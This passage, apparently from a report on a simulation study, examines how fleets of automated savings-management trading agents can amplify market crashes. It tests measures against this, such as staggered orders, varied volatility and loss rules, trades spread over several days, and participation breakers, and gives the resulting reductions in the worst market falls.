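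Splitting orders has similar limits. As the previous section described, splitting each sale into four parts over one cycle prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. If the parts are a minute apart, the first parts of some agents' sales overlap with the last parts of others', and the fleet still sells at its full rate for about a minute. Smaller orders disturb measured volatility less, which is enough to prevent crashes with 200 agents. With 400, the full rate of 467 shares a second is too much for the value traders to absorb, even in small orders.

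The same arithmetic applies to restarting agents after a trading freeze, when their orders could otherwise arrive all at once. If a broker gave each of the 400 agents a random restart time within a ten-minute window, they would sell about 187 shares a second. Judging by the table, that rate could still cause a crash fairly often. Over 20 minutes, the rate would be 93 a second, lower than the 100-agent fleet's.

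Agents that read the news late may also see a correction alongside the false headline. The simulation leaves out this advantage because nobody corrects the headline in it. If a denial appeared after five minutes, every agent on the common cycle would already have read the headline, but about 17% of agents on individual cycles would not have, and they would see the headline and the denial together. Making every agent check the news again just before it places an order would help much more, because three quarters of the orders on the common cycle would not yet have arrived when the denial appeared.

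### Varying the rules and spreading the trades

Agents that manage savings may also sell together because their risk rules react to the same figure. Kohli tested whether it helps to vary those rules or to spread the resulting trades over several days. Varying the rules also staggers the sales. If 100 agents all sell when volatility reaches 15%, a rise from 14% to 16% triggers all of them. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 20%, the same rise triggers only 20.

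The table shows how each measure changed the agents' contribution to the worst five-day market falls, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Measure | Change in worst falls |
|---|---|
| Trades spread over two days | −10% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% |
| Moderately varied risk rules | −43% |
| Strongly varied risk rules | −52% |
| Large random noise in agents' views | +12% |
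| Five-day trades, strongly varied rules and a participation breaker | −63% |

The combination uses the middle version of the participation breaker, which limits the agents' total trading on heavy days. The effects of the combination's three parts partly overlap. If they were independent, the separate results would imply a reduction of about 76%. Adding ten equal model providers and more personal advice left the reduction almost unchanged, at 62%.

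The best measure depends on the rule the agents follow. In the full simulation, when every agent had a volatility target, spreading trades over five days cut the worst falls by 19%, while varying the agents' settings cut them by 65%. Most of the volatility came from the market itself, which the agents could not calm by trading more slowly. In theory, spreading out a sale should reduce the volatility that the sale adds, because volatility rises with the square of each price move. One move of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares, while five moves of 2 add only 20. When every agent halved its shares after a 15% loss, spreading the trades cut the falls by 34%, and varied settings made no clear difference. Kohli therefore recommends varying volatility rules and slowing down the trades that loss rules trigger.

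Adding noise to the agents' views of individual shares made matters worse, although it makes the agents look more independent. If each agent's view has a variance of 1 and the correlation between agents is 0.4, adding unrelated noise with a variance of 1 halves the correlation to 0.2 and doubles the effective number of independent agents in a large fleet from 2.5 to five. But the shared part of their views still has a variance of 0.4, so their combined orders are just as lopsided as before. Each agent also trades on its own noise. In Kohli's simulation, the largest amount of noise raised turnover to about 11 times the value of the portfolio each year and cost clients the equivalent of 2.3% a year.

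Kohli's metric covers only five days, which favors slow trading. Part of a ten-day sale always takes place outside that window, even if the total fall in price is the same. The replays of past crises avoid this problem because they track the largest fall the agents caused at any time. With agents managing 10% of the market, the combined measures reduced that fall by an average of 62% across seven crises. In the replay of 2020, the agents deepened the crash by 2.5 percentage points instead of 8.6, though with only three runs the margin of error is also about 2.5 points.

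The reduction in the worst five-day falls is more robust. Kohli repeated the test under 14 other sets of assumptions, including different rules for price impact, and the combination cut the falls by 59% to 70% every time. It had no measurable cost for clients on average, but when rules vary, two people with the same savings and risk tolerance may sell at different points in a crash, and one of them will do worse.

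Spreading trades over five days even raised clients' risk-adjusted returns slightly, by the equivalent of 0.4% a year, because slower sales move prices less. But Kohli changed the schedule for every agent at once, so the simulation does not show what would happen if one broker sold immediately while the others took five days. That broker's clients would probably get better prices. Other investors could also sell ahead of a fleet that they knew would keep selling for days. If the fleet's owners announced the sales as routine risk control, though, buyers would have less reason to fear that bad news had prompted them, as in Gennotte and Leland's account of portfolio insurance.
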